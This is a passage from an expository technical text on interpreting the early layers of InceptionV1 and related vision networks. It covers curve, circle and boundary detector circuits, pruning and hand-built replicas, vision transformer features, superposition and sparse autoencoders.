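The single filter does not respond at half of all shifts. Adding its negative makes the response independent of polarity, but there is still no response at a shift of 90 degrees until the second pair is added. Max pooling between the two layers makes the response more tolerant of changes in position. The catalogue calls these units complex Gabors and notes that they resemble Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells.

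A complex Gabor unit combines edge channels so that it responds to either a light-to-dark or a dark-to-light edge. It computes an OR over versions of the same pattern rather than detecting an arrangement of edges. Olah and colleagues call this motif "unioning over cases" and find it again in much later layers, where units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a unit that responds to both.

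The second layer of InceptionV1 is therefore unsuited to detecting corners. At most, a unit there could require a vertical and a horizontal edge near the same spot, without specifying which way the corner points. Zeiler and Fergus saw corners in their second layer because its filters are 5×5. The depth at which a kind of feature appears depends partly on filter size.

### Lines, corners and one tiny circle

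The first shapes appear in the third layer, which has 3×3 filters. About a quarter of its 192 units detect lines, responding more strongly to one longer line than to the repeated stripes of a Gabor pattern. Others respond to tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one responds to a very small circle. Each unit covers a window of the image 19 pixels wide.

The circle and the diverging lines are the clearest case of a shape that depends on arrangement. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that both units combine the same kind of line-like complex Gabor channels. At each position around the centre, the circle unit responds to edges at right angles to a line drawn outwards from the centre, while the other unit responds to edges along that line:

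```
circle      diverging lines
/ - \       \ | /
|   |       -   -
\ - /       / | \
```

Take only the channel for vertical edges. Its grids for the two units have positive weights in different places:

```
to the circle unit    to the diverging-lines unit
0 0 0                 0 + 0
+ 0 +                 0 0 0
0 0 0                 0 + 0
```

The real weights are less tidy than this sketch, but the units use the same kinds of channels and differ in where those channels excite them. If a unit simply responded to many edges of various orientations in its window, each channel's weights could be spread evenly over all positions. The weights are much more specific evidence than a picture of a circle next to nine round patches, which a pixel template could also produce.

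The third-layer units all fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shapes. For example, a curve unit responds to a straight edge that touches the curve it detects. As with the toy corner detector, a threshold high enough to prevent this would also make the unit miss complete shapes with slightly weaker contrast.

Olah and colleagues show that some line units also use colour. These units respond more strongly when the colours on the two sides of the line differ, whatever the hues. A colour change that cuts across the line inhibits them. A line unit can therefore combine an arrangement of edges with a union over hues in one set of weights. Other third-layer units respond to colour alone, to hatching, or to coarse and fine textures, and textures and colours begin to make up a large part of the layer.

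### Circles from curves and triangles from lines

In the fourth layer, small circle detectors and units that respond to eyes combine early curve units with the tiny circle detector from the third layer. Each curve excites the circle unit where that curve would lie on a circle: an arch at the top, a bowl at the bottom, and the corresponding arcs at the sides. Some units, which the catalogue calls evolute detectors, respond when the arch and bowl are swapped and so are the side arcs, so that all the curves turn away from the middle.

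The network repeats this construction at larger scales. Medium curve detectors in the fourth layer combine into a medium evolute detector in the fifth, and large curve detectors in the fifth combine into large circle and evolute detectors in the sixth. This repetition supports the claim that later units detect arrangements of earlier features. It also counts somewhat against the idea that each layer must detect something more complex than the one before, since a large circle is still a circle. The pattern is larger, and the unit that detects it may also tolerate more variation.

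The fourth layer also contains triangle detectors, which combine line units, including some for lines shifted away from the centre. Their connections to the next layer suggest that later units mostly use them as multi-edge detectors, or combine them with many others to detect convex boundaries. Little in the early layers seems to depend on whether the image contains a triangle, although in pictures the detectors look like a textbook case of edges combining into lines and lines into shapes.

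This makes sense if a triangle unit, like the third-layer units, also responds to incomplete versions of its pattern. Two sides that meet at an angle would produce a partial response, and partial responses are probably far more common in photographs than triangles. The optimised image shows a triangle, but the next layer receives every response, including the weaker ones, and only the outgoing weights show how the network uses them.

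### Colour by exclusion, and boundaries from several cues

Some fourth-layer units detect the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights of the black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour channels. Roughly, it computes

NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 …)

A single unit could compute this as ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃), where the c's are the colour responses and the 1 is a positive bias. A grey patch gives 1. A patch with two colour responses of 0.3 gives 0.4, and the output falls to 0 once the responses add up to 1 or more. The weights don't require any part to be present, so the pattern can hardly be called an arrangement. The catalogue suggests that such units may help to recognise greyscale photographs, which could be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

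The fourth layer also has units that respond to colour on one side and its absence on the other. Unit 208 in the fifth layer combines several of these, in different orientations, to detect a colourless centre. Voss and colleagues traced its connections back two layers and found that together they inhibit the unit when there is colour in the middle. Other units combine green-purple contrasts around a ring in the same way and respond to a purple spot on green or a green spot on purple. Like circle detectors, these units combine simpler detectors in a particular arrangement, but the simpler detectors respond to colour.

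Boundary detectors are one of the main novelties of the fifth layer, and they combine more than edges. Unit 345 responds to vertical boundaries between objects, or between an object and its background. Its inputs include ordinary edges, colour contrasts, and detectors for line ends and for changes from fine to coarse texture. The positive weights for the texture-change detectors run along a vertical line, so evidence elsewhere in the window contributes less. At each point on the line, several kinds of evidence can excite the unit, and which side has the finer texture mostly doesn't matter.

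Each cue alone is unreliable. The texture-change detectors also fire at the edge between an MP3 player's brushed-metal case and its shiny screen, and on the text of a watermark, though no object ends in either place. Adding up the cues helps because they tend to fail in different places. A strong response to one cue can also make up for a missing one. This was a fault in the corner detector, but it is useful here because an object may differ from an out-of-focus background in texture but hardly at all in colour.

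The texture-change detectors seem to be used mainly for boundary detection. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks the fifth-layer units by the overall strength of their connections to these detectors, and eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries. Negative weights also contribute. They inhibit unit 314, which detects a double boundary, where a change of texture would mean that the object had been interrupted.

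The rest of the fifth layer is mixed. Some units combine curves to detect S-shapes, spirals and sharp bumps. Others detect fur that parts in a particular direction, probably because ImageNet contains many dogs. There are also crude detectors for very small heads, and colour units that resemble those two layers earlier. Many units seem partly specialised for some animal body part but still respond to many other things.

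### Weights multiplied through a bottleneck

The grids for the fourth and fifth layers are less direct than those for the third. In these layers, most of the larger filters don't read the previous layer's channels themselves. A 1×1 convolution first mixes the channels into a smaller number, called a bottleneck, to save computation. In the fourth layer's 5×5 branch, Szegedy and colleagues reduce 192 channels to 16 and then apply 32 filters to those 16. If aₘₖ is the weight from channel k to bottleneck channel m, and wⱼₘ(u, v) is the weight from there to unit j, the grids in the catalogue show

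Wⱼₖ(u, v) = Σₘ wⱼₘ(u, v) · aₘₖ

This is the merger of two convolutions described earlier. It is only approximate here because it ignores the ReLU applied to each bottleneck channel between them. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this but still find it useful to treat the two steps as one set of weights, partly because bottleneck channels are hard to interpret. There are so few of them that each has to carry several kinds of information.

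Ignoring a ReLU can hide a connection completely. Voss and colleagues give the example of the boundary detector, with weights multiplied across a whole layer. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture to the left and right of a boundary. One texture-change detector computes ReLU(L − R), its opposite computes ReLU(R − L), and the boundary detector adds the two. With L = 3 and R = 0, the sum is 3 + 0 = 3. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (L − R) + (R − L) = 0 for any L and R. Multiplying the weights therefore makes fine texture appear to have no effect on the boundary detector, although it excites or inhibits the detector depending on the surroundings. Similar cancellations could occur inside a bottleneck.

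The multiplication can also make a circuit look simpler than it would in another network. The two groups of inputs to the texture-change detectors may be so distinct partly because the bottleneck forces all the filters in a branch to share a few mixtures of channels. However, the researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer residual network, all about 30% of the way through the layers, and similar groups of inputs in networks without that bottleneck. The structure is therefore unlikely to result only from the method or from one network's design.

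The number of weights is another difficulty. A unit in the fourth layer's 5×5 branch has 192 grids of 25 weights, or 4,800 numbers after multiplication. The drawings show the strongest connections. The catalogue's web page let readers open the 50 strongest for any unit, which is some protection against cherry-picking but leaves out many small weights. Small weights can matter together. If ten of the 576 weights in a third-layer filter were 1 and the others 0.05, then with all inputs fully active the large weights would add up to 10 and the small ones could add up to 28. The effect is usually smaller in practice because many channels are inactive at any one position. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights contribute.

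### Families sorted by hand

The researchers defined the families in the catalogue themselves. They suspect that some reflect real groupings, but call many others categories of convenience or have little confidence in them. They wrote whole articles on some units and spent only a few minutes on many others. Distill, the online journal that published the work, presents the series as early-stage exploratory research.

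Network Dissection, an automatic alternative to labelling by hand, matches each unit to the labelled concept that best agrees with its responses. In the fifth layer, it often matched units that look like familiar curve or boundary detectors to objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise. For example, it matched one unit to cats, while the hand-made catalogue lists that unit as a detector for whiskers pointing left. The hand-made label seems more plausible because the unit's receptive field spans at most 91 pixels, but it depends on the judgement of the people who inspected the unit.

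In his slides, Olah estimates that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. If the 80% figure applies to the five layers in the catalogue, about 200 of their 1,056 units remained unexplained. Olah and colleagues also chose some of their published examples for their clean weights. They say that they picked units with a simple relationship for their diagrams of how curve and colour units connect across layers, and that other relationships can be more complicated. The examples show that a trained network contains many readable circuits, but they are not a random sample of its weights.

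Later work has revised a few entries. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. It found that unit 44 in the second layer, which the catalogue left unclassified, contributes to several features: brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. It also separated unit 376 in the fifth layer, a boundary detector that responds more strongly to fur on one side, into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. These are examples from an early report, which doesn't measure how common such cases are. They suggest that some gaps in the catalogue come from units that mix several features, which also makes grids of weights to or from those units harder to read.

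## The curve detector as a test case

Olah's group planned to spend a week on ten curve-detecting units in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 but spent months on them. The group chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether the units of a trained network detect anything meaningful. Olah and colleagues report that some researchers assume that they do, while others suspect that a supposed wheel or ear detector really responds to a texture that tends to accompany the object. Both sides generally accept that first layers contain edge detectors. A curve is only a little more complex than an edge, so curve detectors gave both sides a fairly simple case to argue about.

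Curve detectors are also easy to test, because a program can draw any number of curves with known radius, direction and colour. Only a few layers separate the units from the pixels, so the group could follow the connections all the way back to the image. The task is not trivial, however, because hand-written computer-vision programs have difficulty finding curves in ordinary photographs.

### How the network builds a larger curve

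The ten units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. A circle of that radius is 120 pixels across, but each unit's receptive field is at most 91 pixels wide, so only an arc fits inside it. Each unit responds most strongly to a curve that bulges in a particular direction. An arch and a bowl bulge in directions 180 degrees apart, so the ten units together have to cover all 360 degrees.

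The main inputs are smaller curve units in the fourth layer and line units. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each earlier unit to each later one. For a unit that detects arches, the grids from two kinds of earlier curve unit look roughly like this:

```
from early arch units    from early bowl units
0 0 0 0 0                0 0 0 0 0
0 + + + 0                0 - - - 0
+ 0 0 0 +                - 0 0 0 -
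0 0 0 0 0                0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0                0 0 0 0 0
```

The positive weights form an arch. At each point along it, the later unit responds to a smaller curve that touches the large one, which Olah and colleagues call a tangent curve. Early units with the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit at the same points. If an early unit's preferred orientation differs only slightly from the later unit's, its positive weights are stronger on the side of the arch where it fits better. For example, a curve that bulges up and to the left fits the left half.

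The inhibition has a purpose that some simplified numbers make clear. The curve units in the third and fourth layers have what the group calls echoes, weak responses to curves that bulge the opposite way. Suppose that an early unit gives 1 for its preferred curve, 0.2 for the opposite one and 0.4 for a straight line, and that the later unit applies a weight of 1 to the arch unit and −1 to the bowl unit. At each point that the shape passes through, the contributions are:

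| Shape | Early arch unit | Early bowl unit | Contribution to the later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bowl | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Straight line | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

An arch through all five points gives 4. A straight line gives 0 at any contrast because the two early responses grow together and cancel, much as inhibition cancelled straight edges in the hand-built corner detector. The echo also disappears, as it does in the fifth-layer units. The real network cancels straight lines less completely, and its curve units still respond somewhat to edges in a narrow range of orientations.

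The pattern of weights rotates with the direction that each later unit prefers. The architecture doesn't require this, because a convolutional layer shares its weights across positions but not across orientations. Training had to find a separate set of weights for each of the ten units. Chance could explain an apparent arch in one noisy grid, but it is a much less likely explanation for a pattern that rotates with the preferred direction across the whole family.

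Besides circles, the next layer uses the curve units to detect spirals and three-dimensional shapes. One unit in the sixth layer looks like another curve detector, except that it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the group prefers to call it a tilted-circle detector. The group concedes that labels in this layer are a matter of judgement, because abstract shapes and physical objects are no longer clearly separate there.

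### Photographs that excite unit 379

The group ran its most laborious tests on one of the ten units, number 379. This unit's average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in about 11% of cases. Its activations become exponentially rarer as they get larger.

The group sampled images from the whole range of activations, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had looked only at the strongest examples. The highest activations came from curves that closely matched the unit's optimised image. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or pointed slightly the wrong way. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred direction. The group also tried to make the optimisation produce varied images, which can reveal a second, unrelated preference, but every image still contained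 a curve.

Many of the photographs that most excited unit 379 showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To find out, the group multiplied each fourth-layer unit's activation by its weight to unit 379. These products add up to the unit's value before its own ReLU, apart from the bias and the ReLU in the bottleneck. The group then optimised an image to excite the same fourth-layer units in the same proportions, and the resulting image showed the curves in the photograph.

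For a more systematic test, a researcher who co-wrote the study sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. He used four categories: curves in the preferred direction across most of the image, curves with at least one clear defect, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images without a curve. The categories corresponded well to different levels of activation.

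However, many images that activated the unit were in neither of the first two categories. The group thinks many of them contain faint curves that the labeller missed. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions. As evidence, the group cites optimised images like the ones for the clocks, which show curves in these photographs too. This argument is partly circular because an optimised image shows what the active fourth-layer units respond to. Many of those are curve units, so the image would probably contain curves even if something else in the photograph had activated them.

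The group also used the hand-made labels to estimate how much of the unit's total activity comes from curves. Counting images gives a poor estimate, because weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones and most of the images labelled as curves produced a weak response or none. The group therefore weighted each activation by its size to get its contribution to the unit's expected activation. If a unit fires 90 times with a strength of 1 and 10 times with a strength of 20, the strong responses make up 10% of the count but 69% of the total activation (200 of 290). This weighting is reasonable because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a strong response has more influence than a weak one.

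By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's activity. The group considers this a conservative estimate and attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. But 55% is modest for a unit named after curves, and later layers also receive the other 45%, whatever its cause.

### Drawn curves, corners and rotated photographs

Photographs contain few clean curves, and nobody has recorded their radius or direction. The group therefore drew its own curves, following a common method in visual neuroscience, and varied their direction and curvature in small steps. Some of these drawings raised unit 379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The drawings that activated it most had about the same direction and curvature as the unit's optimised image. The unit can therefore respond strongly to a bare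 curved line, without a clock or any other object around it.

Changing the colour of the drawings or filling in the shapes made little difference to the unit's response. The unit also responds to curves with a wide range of radii. It responds to tight curves over a wider range of directions than gentle ones, because tight curves turn through more directions. The range of curve directions in a shape runs from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle.

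Because the unit tolerates changes in radius, it might respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The group tested this with angles, called corners in earlier sections, at various sizes and rotations. Unit 379 responded when either arm was aligned with the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms together came closest to that curve. The group then rounded off the angles in several steps, and the strongest response increased with each step.

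The unit therefore responds to both corners and curves, but more strongly to curves. One well-placed arm of a corner adds something to the sum, two add more, and a smooth arc adds the most, as expected from a weighted sum of small tangent curves. A strong corner can also produce the same activation as a faint curve, so the unit has the same problem with corners that the toy corner detector had with straight edges.

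The group compared the ten units by rotating photographs that excited one of them. Each unit's response fell in a roughly bell-shaped curve on both sides of its preferred direction, and as one unit stopped firing, its neighbour started. The ten units cover the circle of directions except for a few gaps. Other units that respond to two directions help fill these gaps, and Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features in them.

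Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that all these detectors are partial views of a single continuous representation of direction. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is a group of directions in the layer's activations rather than a single direction. One group of 16 stayed active for curves at every angle. They turned a drawn curve through a full circle and decomposed the group's activity into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation.

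The second wave has the same value for a curve and its opposite, so it could explain the echoes. If θ is the angle from the preferred direction, a unit that combines the first two waves might compute

ReLU(cos θ + cos 2θ + 0.5)

This gives 2.5 at 0 degrees, 0 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees, which is a strong main response and a weak second one in the opposite direction. Because a large enough set of waves can describe any pattern, Fel and colleagues also compared their result with a random baseline and found that it was far from random. If their interpretation is correct, the experiments on unit 379 are still valid, but they describe only part of what the layer represents about curves.

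### A copy with hand-set weights

Optimised images, photographs and drawings show what a unit responds to, but not how it produces the response, as the two corner detectors with identical outputs illustrated. The grids of weights are better evidence of how the unit works, but a person has to interpret them.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their interpretation in *Curve Circuits* by building a network from it. They set every weight by hand, without training, to implement the main ideas of the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. They then showed drawn curves to both networks. The artificial curve units responded approximately like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

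A copy of the curve detector built by hand is stronger evidence than a picture, because whoever sets the weights must choose a number for every connection. If the explanation lacks an essential step, the copy will fail. An image of a curve can make "the unit combines lines into curves" sound convincing even if nobody has worked out which lines, at which positions, with how much inhibition. The copy's success shows that combining lines and small curves in the described way is enough to produce the behaviour.

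The simplified copy's match with the trained network is convincing mainly because its design came from the trained weights, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The match doesn't prove that the trained network works the same way, since a different algorithm could also imitate the responses. A good match is also easier to achieve on clean drawings than on photographs, whose textures and colours may activate the many small connections the copy leaves out.

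### A circle taken apart

The opposite approach is to remove weights from a trained network and see which ones a unit needs. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez did this, mainly with AlexNet, in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022). They asked what justifies leaving out most of the connections in diagrams such as those of Olah's group, and how well the simplified circuit preserves the unit's responses.

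The pruning method scores each sheet of weights by its influence on the chosen unit's activation for a given set of images, then removes the lowest-scoring sheets without retraining the rest. In one extreme case, a third-layer unit depended on 12,864 sheets, but 13 of them were enough to produce activations that correlated closely with the original ones across 2,000 photographs. Although the unit's optimised image looked complicated, the remaining circuit mostly responded to a magenta dot to the right of the centre.

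Hamblin and colleagues then examined a fourth-layer unit that seemed to detect concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations, chose one that excited the unit strongly, and pruned the network to preserve only that response. The pruned circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. Pruning for an arc at a different rotation gave a second circuit with the same properties. In every layer, the two circuits shared less than 10% of their sheets.

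This circuit kept the unit's responses to other sizes and lost only those to other rotations, even though a circuit chosen to preserve one response can be expected to lose others. The unit therefore seems to use a separate set of weights for each part of the circle and to reuse that set at every scale. Hamblin and colleagues established this by intervening in the network, and it is close to what the usual explanation predicts for a circle made of arcs.

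They also tried right-angled corners, which inhibited the unit at every size and rotation. A corner can touch a circle at the ends of its two arms, so it might have partly excited the unit. The inhibition also came from separate circuits for different rotations, again with less than 10% overlap. The unit therefore has weights that specifically count against corners, whereas unit 379 only responds to them less. These detailed results are for a single unit, which the researchers picked because it looked like a circle detector.

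### What the curve explanation leaves out

In the drawings that strongly activated unit 379, barely visible changes in the curve's direction or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations, whereas a good curve detector should respond smoothly. The group found similar sensitivity as early as the edge units of the second layer, so the curve units may inherit it, as the second layer of Krizhevsky's network inherited aliasing from the first. The hand-set weights explain the broad shape of the response, but the drawings vary only in direction and radius, and images with thousands of pixels can probably vary in many more ways that disturb it.

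Curve units also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. These lines appear in the optimised images and slightly increase the activation. The group found this "combing" in line detectors too, and in many networks, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects. An experiment on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex produced a similar pattern, a circle with lines pointing outwards.

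The group proposes several explanations without favouring any. Combing might reflect the perpendicular lines found on many real curves, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. It might help to detect fur, or heighten the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. It might also be a side effect of the way earlier layers build edge detectors. Unless combing is only a side effect, "curve detector" would be an incomplete description of what the unit does for the network.

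It is as unclear here as elsewhere in the network what the many small weights do, although Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing. The pruning experiments suggest that a large share of the small weights may not matter. Hamblin and colleagues removed half the sheets behind each of 896 units in a version of AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and the correlation with the original activations stayed above 0.99. InceptionV1 was trained without such a penalty. Hamblin and colleagues also found that scores based on a weight's influence were a better guide to what a unit needs than the weight's size. A diagram that shows only the largest weights may therefore include connections that hardly matter and omit some that do.

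One person made the labels by hand, and he had also helped develop the explanation he was testing. He couldn't adjust the labels to fit the activations, which were hidden from him, but the labels still depended on his idea of what counts as a curve. A second labeller would have shown how often two people disagree about faint or imperfect curves, which make up a large part of the 55%.

### The same units in other networks

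Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer residual network. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not studied these networks closely. Similar-looking units could still differ in what they detect or how they work. They write that a proper comparison would identify the same features across several layers of each network and then show that similar weights connect them. Hamblin and colleagues took a partial step by examining the weights of the circle unit in AlexNet, but they didn't compare them with those of the circle units in InceptionV1.

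All these networks consist mainly of stacked convolutions, so their architecture could explain the similarity. Vision transformers are a better test. A transformer divides the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and keeps a long list of numbers for each patch. Every layer adds to these lists, which are called the residual stream. It does this partly through attention, which lets each patch take in information from any other patch, so the network does not have to combine neighbouring regions first.

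*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a search for interpretable features in three such networks: one trained on labelled images, one trained on images with captions (CLIP), and one trained on images alone (DINOv2). The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer and described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found these features easier to interpret than single units.

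The features broadly progressed from colours and lines in early layers to objects in later ones. Some early features clearly reflected the division into patches. One first-layer feature of the network trained on labels responded to L-shaped corners aligned with the grid of patches, but not to corners that fell across several patches. Convolutional filters largely avoid this problem because they are applied at closely spaced positions.

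The researchers found curve features in the second layer of the same transformer and tested them with drawn curves, as Olah's group had done. Each feature responded to curves in a particular direction, and together they covered all directions.

To find out what such features depend on, the researchers estimated how strongly each feature influences those in the next layer. For an earlier feature u, a later feature d and a chosen output m, the estimate is

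I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. Suppose that a line feature has an activation of 3 and a median of 1, that each extra unit raises a curve feature by 0.5, and that each extra unit of the curve feature raises m by 2. The connection then has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. Starting from m, the method selects the most important features in the layer below, then those that most influence them, and so on down to the first layer.

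The method found a circuit for a fourth-layer feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in the first layer fed into a line feature in the second, which fed into a simple curve feature in the third. The fourth-layer feature combined curves and lines. The researchers describe this circuit as working similarly to those in InceptionV1.

They checked the method on circuits for classifying 1,500 ImageNet photographs. In the transformer trained on labels, the selected features accounted for 94.1% of the score for the correct category, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. Removing the selected features from one layer lowered the activations of those selected in later layers by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. These results support the method in general, but they don't test the curve circuit,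 which is a single example. Features can also persist from layer to layer because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a connection between two curve features may partly reflect copying.

The comparison with InceptionV1 also lacks evidence about the positions of the lines, which is where the convolutional evidence is best. To keep the circuits small, the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all patches, and their method captures attention only indirectly. The result is good evidence that line features contribute to curve features without a stack of convolutions. But because averaging removes position, the circuit can't show whether the lines have to lie along the curve. The 5×5 grids do show this for unit 379's family.

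## When a single channel is not the unit that gets combined

Unit 379 has one main meaning, so a weight on it plausibly means that a curve at this position is evidence for or against what the later unit detects. Other units in InceptionV1, called polysemantic units, have several unrelated meanings. Unit 55 in the tenth layer, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and nothing that links them.

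A second case shows how this mixing can arise. One unit in the eighth layer detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its window with car windows at the top, as the usual explanation predicts. The weights to the next layer then spread the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another pure car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs, which suggests that the mixing isn't just a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it frees units for more important tasks. Later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

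### Three features in two units

Suppose that a layer has only two units, A and B, and has to represent three features: a dog facing left, a dog facing right, and a car. ("Feature" here means a property of the image that the layer represents, however many units it takes.) Each feature adds a fixed amount to each unit:

```
          left dog    right dog    car
unit A       1            0        0.7
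unit B       0            1        0.7
```

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the standard toy model for this situation. If W is the grid of numbers above and f lists the strengths of the features, then the units have the values x = Wf, and the next layer estimates the features as

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each estimate is a weighted sum of A and B that uses the feature's own column as weights. With a bias of −0.7, the results are:

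| In the image | Unit A | Unit B | Estimate, left dog | Estimate, right dog | Estimate, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When only one feature is present, the estimates identify it correctly, because the car overlaps with each dog by 0.7 and the bias and the ReLU remove exactly this much interference. When both dogs are present at the same position, the strongest estimate is for a car that isn't there. A car twice as strong also causes errors, because it gives 1.4 in both units and raises both dog estimates to 0.7. A fixed bias fails here for the same reason as in the hand-built corner detector.

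Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important, one in each dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so the networks lose less by letting them overlap. Larger layers can store far more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

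These networks learned from synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear what carries over to real networks. The two hidden units in these networks could also take negative values, which a channel can't do after its ReLU, so a convolutional layer can't arrange features in opposite pairs or a pentagon in the same way.

A unit can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough channels for all its features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such units arose incidentally, from noise or from a penalty used in training. The car example is stronger evidence for superposition than unit 4e:55 because it includes the earlier, unmixed unit.

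It still makes sense to start with single channels, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. According to Elhage and colleagues, this encourages features to line up with channels. The residual stream of a transformer has no such preferred directions. The ReLU's effect may help explain why the early layers of InceptionV1 contain so many units that each respond to one feature, but it doesn't guarantee that every feature gets its own channel.

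### What happens to the weights

Suppose that a unit in the next layer has a weight of 0.7 on both A and B, and that these channels have been labelled "left-facing dog" and "right-facing dog" from their strongest photographs. The unit then appears to be a union over cases, detecting dogs facing either way. With a bias of −0.7, however, it is the car detector from the table and ignores either dog alone. With a bias of 0, it outputs 0.7 for either dog and 0.98 for a car. The misreading comes from the labels, which leave out the channels' response to cars.

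Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine them separately. In a convolutional layer, all 25 share one grid of weights. A grid from 4e:55 to a later unit might have positive weights at the bottom because cat legs belong there or because the front of a car does, and we can't tell which from the grid alone.

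### Looking for the features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the hidden features from the units' values. Its input x is the list of all the channels' values at one position of an image. It computes a strength fᵢ for each of a large number of features, and rebuilds the input from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b))

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ holds the weights that detect feature i, dᵢ is its direction, meaning the amount that it adds to each channel, and b is a constant. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise

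‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions need a standard length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The second term, the penalty, separates the car from the dogs. In the sketch, a car gives x = (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder can represent this as a car of strength 1, with a penalty of 1, or as two dogs of strength 0.7, with a penalty of 1.4. Both are exact, so the car's lower penalty gives it the lower total loss. But the car also has the lower loss when two dogs are actually present and x = (1, 1), because a car of strength 1.43 has a penalty of 1.43, while two dogs of strength 1 have a penalty of 2. The method therefore relies on the same assumption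 as superposition, that features which could be confused seldom occur together.

Gorton's autoencoders for the first five layers of InceptionV1 had two to eight times as many features as the layers had channels. She labeled the features by looking at photographs from ten bands of activation, not only the strongest examples. In the fifth layer, some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to drawn curves in several of the directions that no known unit covered.

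The clearest example of splitting is unit 359, which responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the third feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the strengths of the features depend on λ, which the researcher chooses.

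Many features in the fifth layer appeared to be spread over several branches when Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole layer. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and some had almost none there. Curve features were among the most concentrated. Gorton had earlier trained separate autoencoders on one branch of the fourth layer and one branch of the fifth, because each feature seemed likely to stay within the branch whose filter width suited it best. But an autoencoder that receives only one branch can't fully recover a feature that is spread over several, so some features stay hidden.

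Gorton thinks that these examples are representative but didn't test this systematically.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this work to the sixth to tenth layers. Its autoencoders limit the number of active features directly, without a penalty term, by keeping the 32 strongest at each position and setting the rest to zero. In the sixth layer, the 5×5 branch contributed mostly to complex geometric shapes. In the seventh and eighth it contributed to animals in particular poses or positions, and in the ninth and tenth to particular kinds of animal. Colour features in the ninth layer relied heavily on the 1×1 branch, which makes sense because detecting a colour doesn't require comparing positions.

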